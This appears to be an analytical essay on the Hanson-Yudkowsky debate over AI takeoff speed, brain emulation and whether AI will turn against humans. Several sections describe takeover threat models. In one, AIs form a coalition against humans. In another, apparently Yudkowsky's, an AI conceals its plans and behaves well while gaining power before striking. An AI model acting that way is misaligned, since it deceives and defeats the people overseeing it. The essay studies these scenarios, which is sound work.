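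Scanning has improved most. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost more than $7 billion, mostly for people to check the traced connections. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. New methods colour neurons differently, use AI to correct the tracing, and swell the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show its finest parts. These estimates are still projections, and nobody has a complete map of a mouse brain. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

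The cell models are further behind. Biologists have known the complete wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, for nearly four decades. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong memo from 2026, its best simulation can wriggle but cannot learn. Learning changes the connections between neurons over hours and days, and researchers cannot watch this happen across a living brain because the most detailed scans destroy the tissue. Even for the worm, the best recordings cover only half its neurons for a few minutes. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which Schons worked on, Zanichelli and colleagues name experimental data as the main bottleneck. They think faithful copies of brains with fewer than a million neurons are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly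 on emulation.

Computing power is less of an obstacle to making one em than to making ems cheap. The 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation at natural speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. At the middle estimate of 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips expected to exist by the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems. Hanson's em economy would begin only once an em costs less than a human worker.

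### How the forecast has fared

AI is far ahead of brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* was written with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that drafted most of the appendices and helped estimate what an emulation would cost. No emulation of any animal can do such work. The author expects AI to match humans within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and thinks emulation is unlikely to arrive first.

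*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, had already given this point to Yudkowsky. It counted the point as small because both men had been very unsure about dates and, in the reviewer's reading, Hanson thought emulation only slightly more likely to come first. Hanson said in 2008 that he and Yudkowsky disagreed "modestly" about the odds. The evidence has favored AI more strongly since the review, and emulation would now have little chance unless AI stalled for decades.

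Hanson's mistake was mostly to trust the older AI researchers, and his dates for emulation have held up better. He expected emulations two to six decades after 2008, between 2028 and 2068, and the later part of that range is still possible. Schons expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, gives a similar estimate. Both have ties to the 2025 report, so their estimates are not independent confirmation, and people who work on a technology are often optimistic about it.

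Some others at the time also saw promise in brain emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Brain emulation was among the answers of 46% of respondents at conferences on general AI, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors included it.

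Some readers think Hanson's economic analysis will still apply even if his forecast of ems is wrong. In *Welcome to the decade of Em*, Ozyrus (2023) suggested that agents built on language models might take the place of ems. A firm can copy such an agent as easily as it could copy the lawyer in Hanson's example, so his argument about falling wages could still apply. His predictions about clans and their politics fit less well, because they depend on the workers being copies of particular people.

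Hanson has not changed his mind much. After the early text and image generators GPT-3 and DALL-E made the news, he still thought an em "a bit more likely" than a language model to reach human level first, and he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150. A Foresight Institute page lists a talk he gave on *The Age of Em* in 2026.

He has also defended the book without assuming that ems come first. In it he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of usefully informing the future, or 30% if his main assumptions held. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised the 5% to 80%. He reasoned that ordinary software might take over most mental work, partly because computers improve and brains do not. Ems would run on the same computers, which would remove that advantage and let them win back many of the jobs. He thought the book would remain a fairly good guide even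 if ems earned only 10% of world income. The argument depends on no team inventing a general AI that outclasses human minds at nearly everything, a scenario Hanson considered "crazy". If AI gets that far before the first em, there may be few jobs left for ems to win back.

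## Why Hanson would wait, and why he does not fear an AI revolt

Hanson thinks most of the work on controlling intelligent machines can wait, whichever kind comes first. He gave his reasons in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), where he also complained that people in the field no longer engaged with him. His argument starts from a future in which AI spreads the way earlier broad technologies, such as energy and transport, did.

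### A world of ordinary AI

In that future, AI systems improve no faster than customers can find uses for them. Each is about as specialised as a human worker is now, so one system might schedule taxis while another checks invoices. People mostly deal with problems as they appear. Hanson put AI's share of the economy in 2022 at under 5%, and thought people had only vague ideas of what AI would look like if its share were much larger.

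People mostly help and hurt each other through roles, such as employer and employee, or army and rival army. If AIs take over these roles, Hanson expects them to do most of their harm through the same roles, where competition already limits it. A worker can leave a bad employer, and rival armies constrain each other. AIs may be smarter than the people they deal with, but those people will have AI advisers and the AIs will have rivals. Hanson adds that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people don't seem much worse off for dealing with them over the last few centuries.

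He then considers what would happen if owners lost control of an AI. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors would be harder to stop, as would one that ran an army and ignored its government. Hanson grants that such an AI might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies. But he regards this as a kind of coup, which owners and governments already risk from managers and generals. He thinks the usual safeguards are mostly good enough.

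He also thinks a coup would mainly hurt the owners. If an AI takes over one company, that company's shareholders lose their money, but other companies are not especially threatened. A runaway car or a failing nuclear plant can hurt bystanders, and for those cases Hanson would rely on liability insurance.

The comparison is weakest for armies, since a general who seizes power can harm many people outside the government he was supposed to obey, and no insurer could pay for a major war. It also treats each coup as a separate event, but if a thousand firms rent copies of the same AI, a fault that turns one copy against its owner is probably present in all of them.

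### Why waiting might pay

Hanson argues that people have usually learned to control a system by knowing in detail how it works, and nobody yet knows that about future AI. Money saved now could also pay for more research later. A million dollars that earns 5% a year above inflation grows to about $4.3 million in thirty years, and the researchers it would then pay for would have real machines to study.

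In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He argued that those people would not know enough to be useful. The interviewers suggested that early work could at least build a field of AI safety researchers, but Hanson thought it was "crazy" to build one long before anyone needed it.

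Hanson accepts that foom would be an exception. If AI will take 200 years on average but could appear fully formed in any year, there is a half-percent chance that it arrives next year, and nobody could do much about it afterwards. He agreed that this would be a good reason to start work now.

The calculation changes if AI needs many separate advances, such as a hundred that take two years each on average. The expected total is still 200 years, but if each advance arrives at random after the one before it, the standard deviation of the total is only 20 years. The chance that all hundred arrive within a decade is then practically nil, so people would have plenty of warning.

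But this assumes that they know roughly how much work is left. If nobody can tell whether five advances remain or a hundred, steady progress does not guarantee a long wait. Hanson answered that experienced AI researchers could judge how much remained, and that they agreed AI was not close. His case for waiting depends heavily on that judgment. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

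Hanson had other reasons for waiting. He expected visible signs of trouble before it was too late, and he worried that early alarms would teach the public to dismiss later ones as scaremongering. He also thought AI took up too much attention from people who think seriously about the future. He said they should study each scenario roughly in proportion to its likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. In a discussion with readers, he accepted that a few people should work on AI risk now, so they could warn everyone else if a problem was approaching.

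Those readers doubted that money was the main constraint. They argued that a safety researcher who does something else today does not produce several researchers in thirty years, and that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein. Hanson replied that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time. He may be right about work that many teams can share, such as testing a finished product for faults. But when each idea depends on the one before, a large budget cannot fully make up for a late start. Some readers thought AI safety involved hard philosophical problems of this kind, but Hanson was sceptical that solving them would help much.

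### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in an online comment on the 2022 post that Hanson had given his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. Many people who expect smooth progress still fear an AI coup, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Kokotajlo wanted Hanson to read them and say which of their premises he rejected. Kokotajlo suggested using his story *What 2026 Looks Like* as a test. Hanson could point out what was implausible and propose something better, and they would continue the revised story until they reached a coup.

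Hanson read the story but didn't see why anyone should prepare for it. Kokotajlo explained that he had never written the ending. In the continuation he found most plausible, misaligned chatbots (ones with goals their makers did not intend) would plan strategically by around 2027 and would surpass humans at persuasion and coding. They would gain influence slowly, then quickly as AI sped up research. He expected the catastrophe in 2027 or 2028. A "singularity" might follow around 2030, but a coalition of AIs would firmly control the world's direction well before then.

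Hanson said he could believe that AIs would become powerful, but he doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. This is the crux of the disagreement, because competition among AIs protects people only if the AIs keep each other in check.

Kokotajlo thought that even AIs no better than humans at coordinating would probably join a coup once it was likely to succeed. Unless someone solves alignment, the problem of giving AIs the intended goals, their goals will differ systematically from ours. Even AIs that disagree among themselves could then see "AIs against humans" as the obvious division, much as European colonisers joined in conquering native peoples while fighting each other.

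He also considered other possible alliances. Humans and most of the AIs could unite against a single AI, but someone would then have to be the next victim. Humans would become less useful as allies as the AIs grew stronger. Early on, AI factions might win human followers with false promises and get rid of them later. There might not be rival factions at all, since many AIs could be copies of one model or products of very similar training.

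Kokotajlo expected AIs to become better than humans at coordinating, perhaps because they could read each other's source code. He thought developers might be able to prevent this by training AIs to betray each other, but did not expect them to do so by default.

Kokotajlo had compared the fate of humans under AI to that of horses under humans. Hanson replied that horses are terrible at coordination, and that they did not build humans or give each human a place in horse society serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage, but thought they would waste it if they made very capable AIs without solving alignment. He made up a story to explain why having AIs start out as servants would not help much.

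Atlantis is a farming empire in the middle of the Atlantic, with roughly the technology of the ancient Greeks. Cliffs line its entire coast, so no army can land without permission. Europeans discover it in 1500 and trade peacefully. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs. Their religion lets them use European technology but forbids them to understand it or to learn a foreign language, so they can never catch up. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy, including its management and research. Both groups have modern weapons, but the Europeans are much better at using them.

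Kokotajlo said that, by Hanson's reasoning, the Atlanteans should not worry, because the change was gradual and the Europeans arrived as servants. He found this very implausible given history, and thought the Atlanteans should fear losing their power or their lives long before 1800.

The story is a good answer to the idea that a group will stay harmless because its members started out as servants. It is less useful on the point Hanson disputed, that AIs would side with each other. Readers will expect the Europeans to do so, since they have much in common and their employers are forbidden to learn their languages. An AI built to serve one firm may have no such attachment to an AI built to serve a rival.

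### Whether a revolt would pay

Hanson explained more fully why AIs might leave people alone in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He first considered a mild revolt in which AIs free themselves but take little else. Since AIs are easy to copy, competition would push their wages close to the cost of running them, as in his economy of ems. An AI's ownership of itself would therefore be worth little, and people could do well by owning other things. Hanson advised against enslaving any AI that might resent it, and thought the main danger was that people would be too afraid to free such AIs.

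In what Hanson called a "grabbier" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies would take other property too, and most humans might be killed or starve. He accepts that this could happen, with or without AI. Working adults today could kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks they hold back mostly out of fear of punishment and social disapproval, and less out of kindness. Anyone who starts such a revolution should also worry about becoming a victim of the next one.

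To see how this fear could protect people, suppose ten groups of AIs each own 7% of the world's wealth and humans own the remaining 30%. If the groups take the humans' share and divide it equally, each ends up with 10%. But if doing so gives each group more than a 30% chance of losing everything in a later seizure, each would do better on average by leaving the humans alone.

The deterrent would be much weaker if the groups could agree to target only humans. Workers also have a reason to spare retired people, since most workers expect to retire one day, and AIs would have no similar reason to spare humans. Hanson's argument therefore works only if the AIs distrust each other or depend on laws that protect everyone.

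Hanson also expects firms to design AIs to think and act roughly like people so that they fit into human jobs. Because the firms and their customers will bear most of the losses from mistakes, he thinks they have good reason to test how an AI behaves in unusual situations and whether it deceives them, as employers already do with people. One reader objected that checks designed for deceptive humans might not work on something far more intelligent.

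Hanson also expects AIs to gain some wealth and influence without a revolt. When a company's owners cannot see what its manager is doing, she can keep some of the benefits for herself, which economists call "agency rents". Hanson says research on these rents does not support the idea that they grow as the agent becomes more intelligent than the owner. But that research is about human agents, so it is weak evidence about much larger gaps in intelligence.

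### Making near misses expensive

Hanson later proposed a policy that he thought would make sense whether the risk of foom was high or low. In *Foom Liability*, he listed the conditions for this scenario. An AI must find an unusually large improvement that works on many kinds of task and remains secret. It must also become an agent that pursues goals, and those goals must change radically without its owners noticing or acting until it is too late. A reader of his Quillette essay, which contains a similar list, replied that the change of goals was unnecessary, since an AI could have the wrong goals before it began to improve.

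Because the full scenario is so specific, Hanson reasoned that many near misses should occur for every disaster. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also take precautions against the worst case. He proposed the formula

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *D* is the damages owed and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose *M*, an amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

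- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and an AI does $10 million of harm. The owner would owe $11 million if none of these conditions contributed, $44 million if two did and $704 million if six did.

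Liability would be strict, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Owners would also need enough insurance to pay any damages. Hanson later added that part of a large award should go to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) why ordinary damages are inadequate. If an AI killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil also favours punitive damages, which exceed the harm suffered. One LessWrong writer, in a response to Hanson also called *Foom Liability*, at first thought his rules would nearly amount to a ban on general AI. On reflection, the writer preferred them to a pause or ban and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories should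 carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he could see the policy helping if governments enforced it worldwide. The policy still depends on courts discovering and punishing failures before any AI succeeds. A capable AI that waited until it was likely to win might produce no near misses.

### Fear of descendants unlike us

In 2022 Hanson noted that some people worry AI could upset the fragile mix of habits, beliefs and institutions that makes the present world worth living in. People have raised similar concerns about immigration, gay marriage and genetic engineering. He thought anyone with this worry should try to slow change in general, not AI in particular.

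He developed the idea in his 2023 piece *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. After four decades around futurists, he had noticed that people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. ChatGPT had given the public an unusually vivid glimpse of such a future. Hanson pointed out that human culture is flexible and has changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years. He expected that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If it does, our human descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and may come into conflict with us while we are still alive.

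He saw foom as a more extreme version of this future, in which the descendants would be machines and change would come implausibly fast. He conceded that a single dominant AI would be less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of humans it had left behind. But he worried that frightened voters would stop AI, as he thought they had stopped nuclear energy fifty years earlier, and then stop the next big advance too.

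One reader replied that he and many of his friends generally welcome new technology but believe AI could kill everyone. Hanson may be right about most people's motives, but people who dislike change can still be right that a particular change is dangerous.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson called the attitude "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). In his reconstruction, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder us or to fill the future with things we consider worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he puts the extra fear down to prejudice in favour of one's own group.

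Carlsmith replied that it is reasonable to fear some differences. For example, if your neighbour likes murder and you don't, you have good reason to keep him away from your children. He added that Yudkowsky and others with similar fears generally care about the welfare of any AI that can feel and do not object to minds made of silicon.

He thought Hanson was too quick to assume that AIs trained to work in a human economy would acquire human values. He also doubted that laws against killing people would still restrain AIs that held most of the hard power. A commenter on his essay defended Hanson by pointing out that clever people could unite to defeat everyone else, but don't see themselves as a group with shared interests. Another replied that this comparison assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned with people. If they aren't, the result for humans could be much the same even if the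 AIs never form a single coalition.

Carlsmith found Hanson's claim about human descendants more interesting. If their values will drift until we would be horrified by them, even after careful thought, then people who care about the future seem to have more reason to control it. Hanson wants the opposite conclusion, and points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not impose their values on us. But almost anyone would be glad that their own values won, including a future race that wanted to maximise suffering. Carlsmith proposed asking whether the Greeks would approve of our values on reflection. Aristotle might, if someone could convince him that slavery is wrong. Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values change.

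Carlsmith still found Hanson's discomfort with controlling future minds important, and thought people working on AI alignment should share some of it. Carlsmith's criticism is strongest against the claim that fear of AI is mere prejudice, and it does not refute Hanson's warning about excessive control.

### What counts as doom

People in this debate often compare their P(doom), the probability they give to AI ending in catastrophe. Shapira, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, his 2024 post about their debate, puts Hanson's at under 1% and his own at around 50%. But a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* had called a similar figure a common misconception, and recalled Hanson giving a 30% chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI. The commenter had seen this on Twitter but had no recent link. These figures are about different events:

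| Probability | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Hanson, 2008 | One hand-written AI goes suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful |
| "much less than one percent" | Hanson, 2023 | A foom in which the AI's goals change and it kills everyone |
| Under 1% | Shapira, for Hanson | "Doom", without a definition |
| About 30% | Commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, for Hanson | Human extinction within a year of human-level AI |
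| 1% to 50% | Another forum reader, for Hanson | Wider risk of catastrophe from AI, including ems |

Only the two estimates in Hanson's own words can safely be attributed to him, and both are about foom. Neither covers a revolution by many AIs, which he considers possible, or a sudden shift to an economy run by AI, in which he thinks most humans might starve without enough charity. To protect people against such a shift, he suggested insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if machines suddenly took most jobs.

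A 30% chance of extinction would therefore be compatible with a chance of foom below 1%. At the growth rates Hanson projects, the economy could grow thousands of times over in the first year after human-level AI without any single system taking control. But the 30% figure is still hearsay, and it can't be treated as his estimate unless he has stated it himself.

"Extinction" can mean different things to Hanson and his critics. If biological humans died out while ems prospered, that would strictly count as human extinction, but Hanson considers ems far more human than other kinds of AI. Another commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* noted that many people, including Yudkowsky, would regard Hanson's optimistic future as doom.

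## Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local takeoff

Hanson makes an exception for a foom in his arguments for waiting and for trusting competition, so their strength depends on how likely a foom is. In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that AI would probably go through a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

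His usual example was molecular nanotechnology, machines the size of molecules that can build other things, including copies of themselves. The AI could start without its own factory by emailing designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and using the proteins as its first tools.

Yudkowsky supported this forecast with four claims. An AI that improves itself would break with all earlier history. A few deep insights separate weak AI from strong AI. A small biological change was enough to separate humans from chimpanzees. And AIs built in different ways could not easily trade what they had learned, so one project would keep its gains.

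### Improvement that feeds on itself

People have always used their inventions to make better inventions, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that nobody could use farming, science or computing to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its advances to improve its own mind, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in the economic record.

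His post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this with owning a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it gets more each year. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI's growth would be as orderly as compound interest. He expected that either improvements would soon stop leading to further improvements, or growth would accelerate sharply. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

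A sudden gain in hardware might also turn a slow AI into a fast one. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. The AI then took over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the bigger system.

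Hanson replied that tools often improve each other in this way. In his and Yudkowsky's collected posts, he wrote that such "storms of mutual improvement usually run out quickly". He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

*Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström's review, illustrates the point with a rough calculation. Even if an AI's own thinking accounted for 90% of research and took no time, the other 10% would limit the speedup to a factor of ten. To go faster, the AI would also have to speed up the experiments and deliveries. Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered this.

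Yudkowsky's best answer is that an AI would choose the improvements with the shortest wait. A change that multiplied its ability by 100 in a year would be worse than one that added 0.1% every hour, because the hourly gains would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year. This works only if the hourly gains continue, which Hanson doubted. Self-improvement is still a good reason to expect faster progress, but Hanson's reply removes the presumption of runaway growth.

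### A few deep insights

Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), writing that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture is mostly about deep insights. His example of such an insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things affect which others, and with what probability. A mind that knows to look for causes can learn about any subject, rather than knowing only the facts it was given.

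Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about Cyc, a project that was building a huge store of common-sense facts by hand. Hanson wrote a post called *I Heart Cyc*, while Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

If only a few insights are missing, the team that finds the last one could leap far ahead. Yudkowsky expected the sharpest jump to come when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

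The strongest objection here is Hanson's reply that useful tools need thousands of small insights and that powerful ideas about architecture are very rare. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* added another objection. The reader expected a true AI to have a fairly short program, already well optimised by its programmers, while the mind would be a vast set of numbers produced by learning. The AI might understand those numbers no better than people understand their own brains. Today's language models fit this description closely.

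By 2013 Yudkowsky had also listed a route that needs no new insight. Somebody with money might apply an unprecedented amount of computing power to methods that "don't entirely fail to scale". This route avoids Hanson's objection, but a project that large is hard to picture as a cheap program in a basement.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have reached the Moon. Natural selection produced the difference in a few million years by blind trial and error. Yudkowsky saw no sign in the fossil record that each step took ten times as long as the one before. He inferred that engineers, who can plan ahead, should not expect AI to become much harder to improve just as it reaches human level.

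Yudkowsky also argued from the energy that brains use, which in humans is about 20% of the body's supply. A mutation might let the brain do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor the lower energy use and the brain would shrink. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it took. Yudkowsky admitted that this shows very little about how large the returns were.

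Hanson attributed human power to culture. People can talk, write and build on the work of earlier generations, and they far outnumber chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, a better mind might not produce another leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. He answered that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. AIs could copy whole skills from one mind to another, so thousands of Einsteins could share their thoughts directly. But he granted that such a threshold is hard to confirm or rule out from growth records.

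The comparison remains good evidence that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects, but it is much weaker evidence that one mind can outgrow a society, because humans pulled ahead as a large population that shared knowledge. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that the gap between the species only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in intelligence.

### Why one project would keep the gains

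Chimpanzees never caught up with humans because the genes that improved human brains did not reach them. Countries can catch up with each other because knowledge crosses borders. When Yudkowsky wrote his 2013 report, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, which he attributed to China's ability to import knowledge that others had already produced. His case for a local takeoff requires AI projects to be more like separate species than like trading countries.

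In the most local version, every AI stores its knowledge in its own way, so a rival would find it easier to download the original data and relearn everything than to use what the first AI had learned. The leading projects would keep their methods secret, as hedge funds do. If the leader's ability rose sharply at the end, a seven-day lead could be enough for it to shut down or restrict everyone else.

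Yudkowsky also described the opposite extreme, in which selling an innovation earns more than hoarding it, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. This is close to Hanson's view that AI designs will converge.

Hanson's point about shared standards is a strong reply to the claim that AIs could not trade knowledge. Rivals might also copy a training method even if they could not use anything the leader's AI had learned. But shared standards do not stop a company from keeping secrets, and Yudkowsky thought that large enough returns would produce a single winner anyway. If a simple trick made an AI superintelligent within five seconds, the runner-up would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. He did not think this example was plausible, but it shows that a small lead can be decisive if ability rises steeply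 enough.

### The return on self-improvement

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about how steeply an AI's intelligence would rise. Yudkowsky asks how much a mind gains by using its thinking to become a better thinker. He starts with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team switched on in Chicago in December 1942. Splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows if *k* is above one.

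In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both the return per round and how long each round takes.

If AI's equivalent of *k* is below one, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, the result resembles steady economic growth, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed this. If it is well above one and each round of self-improvement is short, the result is a foom.

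A simple equation can illustrate the difference. It is not a forecast, and its numbers are invented. If *I* is an AI's current ability, suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*ᵖ

where *c* sets the initial speed and *p* is the power that determines how much extra ability helps with further improvement. With a starting ability of 1 and *c* at 0.5 per year, ability grows as follows:

| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
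|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |

When *p* is below one, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. When *p* is exactly one, growth is exponential and ability doubles about every 17 months. Above one, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if *p* is 1.5, ability becomes infinite after four years. Physical limits would have to slow a real machine's growth at some point before then.

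The columns are almost the same after a year, so early measurements might not show which one applies. If a rival starts six months late, the leader is at first about 1.3 times as able in both cases. That ratio stays about the same when *p* is one, but it reaches 36 after 3.9 years when *p* is 1.5, so a runaway could turn a small lead into a single winner.

A high *p* does not guarantee that any of this happens in hours. If *c* were a tenth as large, the runaway would take forty years. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* similarly complained that the post's growth equation can't be used to tell a fast takeoff from a slow one without an estimate of the growth rate.

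Yudkowsky answered that progress at a human pace would be a coincidence. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he calculated that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, which he considered a narrow range. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* replied that an AI's progress would at first be tied to human time, because people would do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and the AI would still rely on the human economy for parts. This is a good reason to expect a slow start, though it matters less once the AI does most of the research itself.

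Yudkowsky's evidence on returns is mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. Better software helped them much more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and used about a fifth of the computing power. The number of scientific papers doubles roughly every 27 years, but Yudkowsky suspected that many fields still make about the same amount of progress each year. He concluded that no single growth law covers all these cases, and he called for a model that would explain them together. His report sets out what someone would need to measure, but it does not show that the return for AI is above one.

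Yudkowsky also repeated his objection that Hanson's model of an em economy leaves out the returns from better minds. In response to a draft, Hanson said that omitting them from a formal model did not mean he thought they were negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought the omission would make Hanson's growth estimates too low.

### Deep learning and a slower takeoff

In written discussions in September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for against Hanson. He thought this showed that events could be more extreme than the predictions he was sure of, and he did not count it in Hanson's favor. But this faster progress does weaken his claim about deep insights, because developers got a long way by applying more computing power to fairly general methods.

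He now distinguished AI progress driven by developers from AI improving itself. Developers might improve AI quickly for a while by using more computing power and longer training, but he did not claim to know how quickly. He was much more confident that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, could improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He thought a less capable AI might also do so.

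Yudkowsky's fear of disaster had never depended on a takeoff within hours. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that even a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson answered in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

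By 2021 Yudkowsky was describing an AI that would hide its own plans. It would care more about winning than about winning quickly, so it would behave well while it gained power. It might wait for its chance of success to rise from 90% to 99% or higher, and then kill everyone within seconds. He thought an AI might plot openly before it learned to conceal its plans, but he expected its developers to train away the visible signs and carry on, so the problem would seem to disappear as it became more dangerous.

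Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. That claim does not specify how long the takeoff would last.

Other writers have moved away from the original picture too. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), says the scenario in which a small team's AI quickly becomes superintelligent was commonly discussed "a decade or two ago". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include research that people still do almost entirely themselves.

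A slower takeoff makes it harder to explain why there would be only one winner. As a reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* pointed out, the longer a foom takes, the more likely another AI is to be going through one too. An AI that prepares in secret for years has to hide from these rivals as well as from people. Hanson's faith in competition is therefore more plausible if takeoff is slower, provided the rivals do not join forces against humans.

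## Researchers who expect gradual takeoff and still fear disaster, and whether they credited Hanson

Many AI safety researchers agree with Hanson that AI will change the economy over years, in the hands of many companies, before any machine is strong enough to take over. They also agree with Yudkowsky that people could still lose control of it. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the essay that did most to define this position.

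### What Christiano meant by "slow"

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. To make this testable, he predicted that "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" will end before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles" begins. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one.

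An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or a little under 3% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore very fast by ordinary standards, and faster than what Nick Bostrom calls slow. Bostrom, whom AI Impacts quotes, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

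Christiano thought a slow takeoff would bring more change sooner, because weaker AI systems would already be having large effects. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* warned that by "slow takeoff" Christiano meant something like an even faster takeoff without a sharp break.

The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how little warning the definition guarantees. Suppose AI can replace human workers in any job, AI output triples every year while human output grows by 3% a year, and both are 100 in year 0.

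| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 90 | – |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
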